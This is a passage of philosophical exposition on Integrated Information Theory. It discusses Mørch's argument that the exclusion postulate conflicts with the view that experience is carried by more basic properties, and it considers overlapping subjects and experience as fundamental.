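Mørch shows that the exclusion rule conflicts with the carrier view, even though it seems to be just what that view needs. IIT calculates phi at whatever level of detail gives the highest value, which for a brain may well be neurons rather than atoms. In that case, a carbon brain and a silicon brain whose neurons behaved alike would have exactly the same experience. But carbon and silicon atoms behave differently, and on the carrier view such differences must come from differences in felt qualities. The brains' experiences are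 the same, and exclusion means the atoms have no experiences of their own, so no difference in felt qualities remains to explain why the atoms behave differently.

Dropping exclusion would restore the atoms' experiences, but it would also give experience to nations, galaxies and countless overlapping groups of neurons in each head. Calculating phi only for the smallest particles would let the atoms' differences show up in the brain's experience. But single neurons might then have more phi than the whole brain, in which case each head would contain billions of small subjects and no person. Mørch thinks smaller changes to either rule could remove the conflict. The conflict arises because IIT identifies an experience with a structure, regardless of what lies beneath it, whereas the carrier view identifies the experience with what lies beneath.

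### Whether experience depends on the neighbours

Exclusion also makes a system's experience depend on things outside it, as with the two brains that surgeons gradually connect. Suppose a woman's experience belongs to a group of neurons. All of those neurons except one at the edge form a smaller group, which has no experience of its own. If the neuron at the edge died, the smaller group would have an experience, even if nothing within it changed at that moment. It is hard to believe that an experience could begin this way, as a man becomes the tallest person in a room when someone taller leaves.

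In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019), Mørch concludes that being conscious can't be identical with having the most integrated information, but adds that the problem also arises outside IIT. It arises for anyone who accepts three claims that each seem reasonable: whether something has experience depends only on what it is like in itself, conscious systems don't overlap, and more basic properties make up experience. Suppose a conscious group of neurons would still be conscious if one of them died. By the first and third claims, the remaining neurons have an experience whether or not that neuron is alive. While it is alive, there are two overlapping subjects, which the second claim rules out.

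Someone could accept that the subjects overlap. A cloud has no exact edge, and many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be called the cloud, yet people sensibly count one cloud. The subjects in the woman's head would have almost the same thoughts, and none could notice the others. But each would feel her toothache, so it is less clear that counting them as one is harmless.

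Barrett and colleagues instead let experience depend on its surroundings, but this leaves the headache as odd as before. Some defenders of IIT hold that only conscious systems truly exist, so the smaller group doesn't truly exist and there is no real thing there that lacks experience. But then the woman's own existence depends on her neurons having more phi than groups that don't truly exist, and it is hard to see how such groups could matter.

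The remaining option is to deny that experience is made up of more basic properties. Perhaps it is fundamental and, by a law of nature, whatever has the most integrated information has it. The dead neuron would then matter to experience as a stove matters to a pan, whose heat depends on the stove but is in the pan. This allows experience to be intrinsic and rules out overlapping subjects, but it gives up the claim that experience is integrated information. IIT would become a law of the kind Chalmers was looking for, under which only information with maximal phi is felt.
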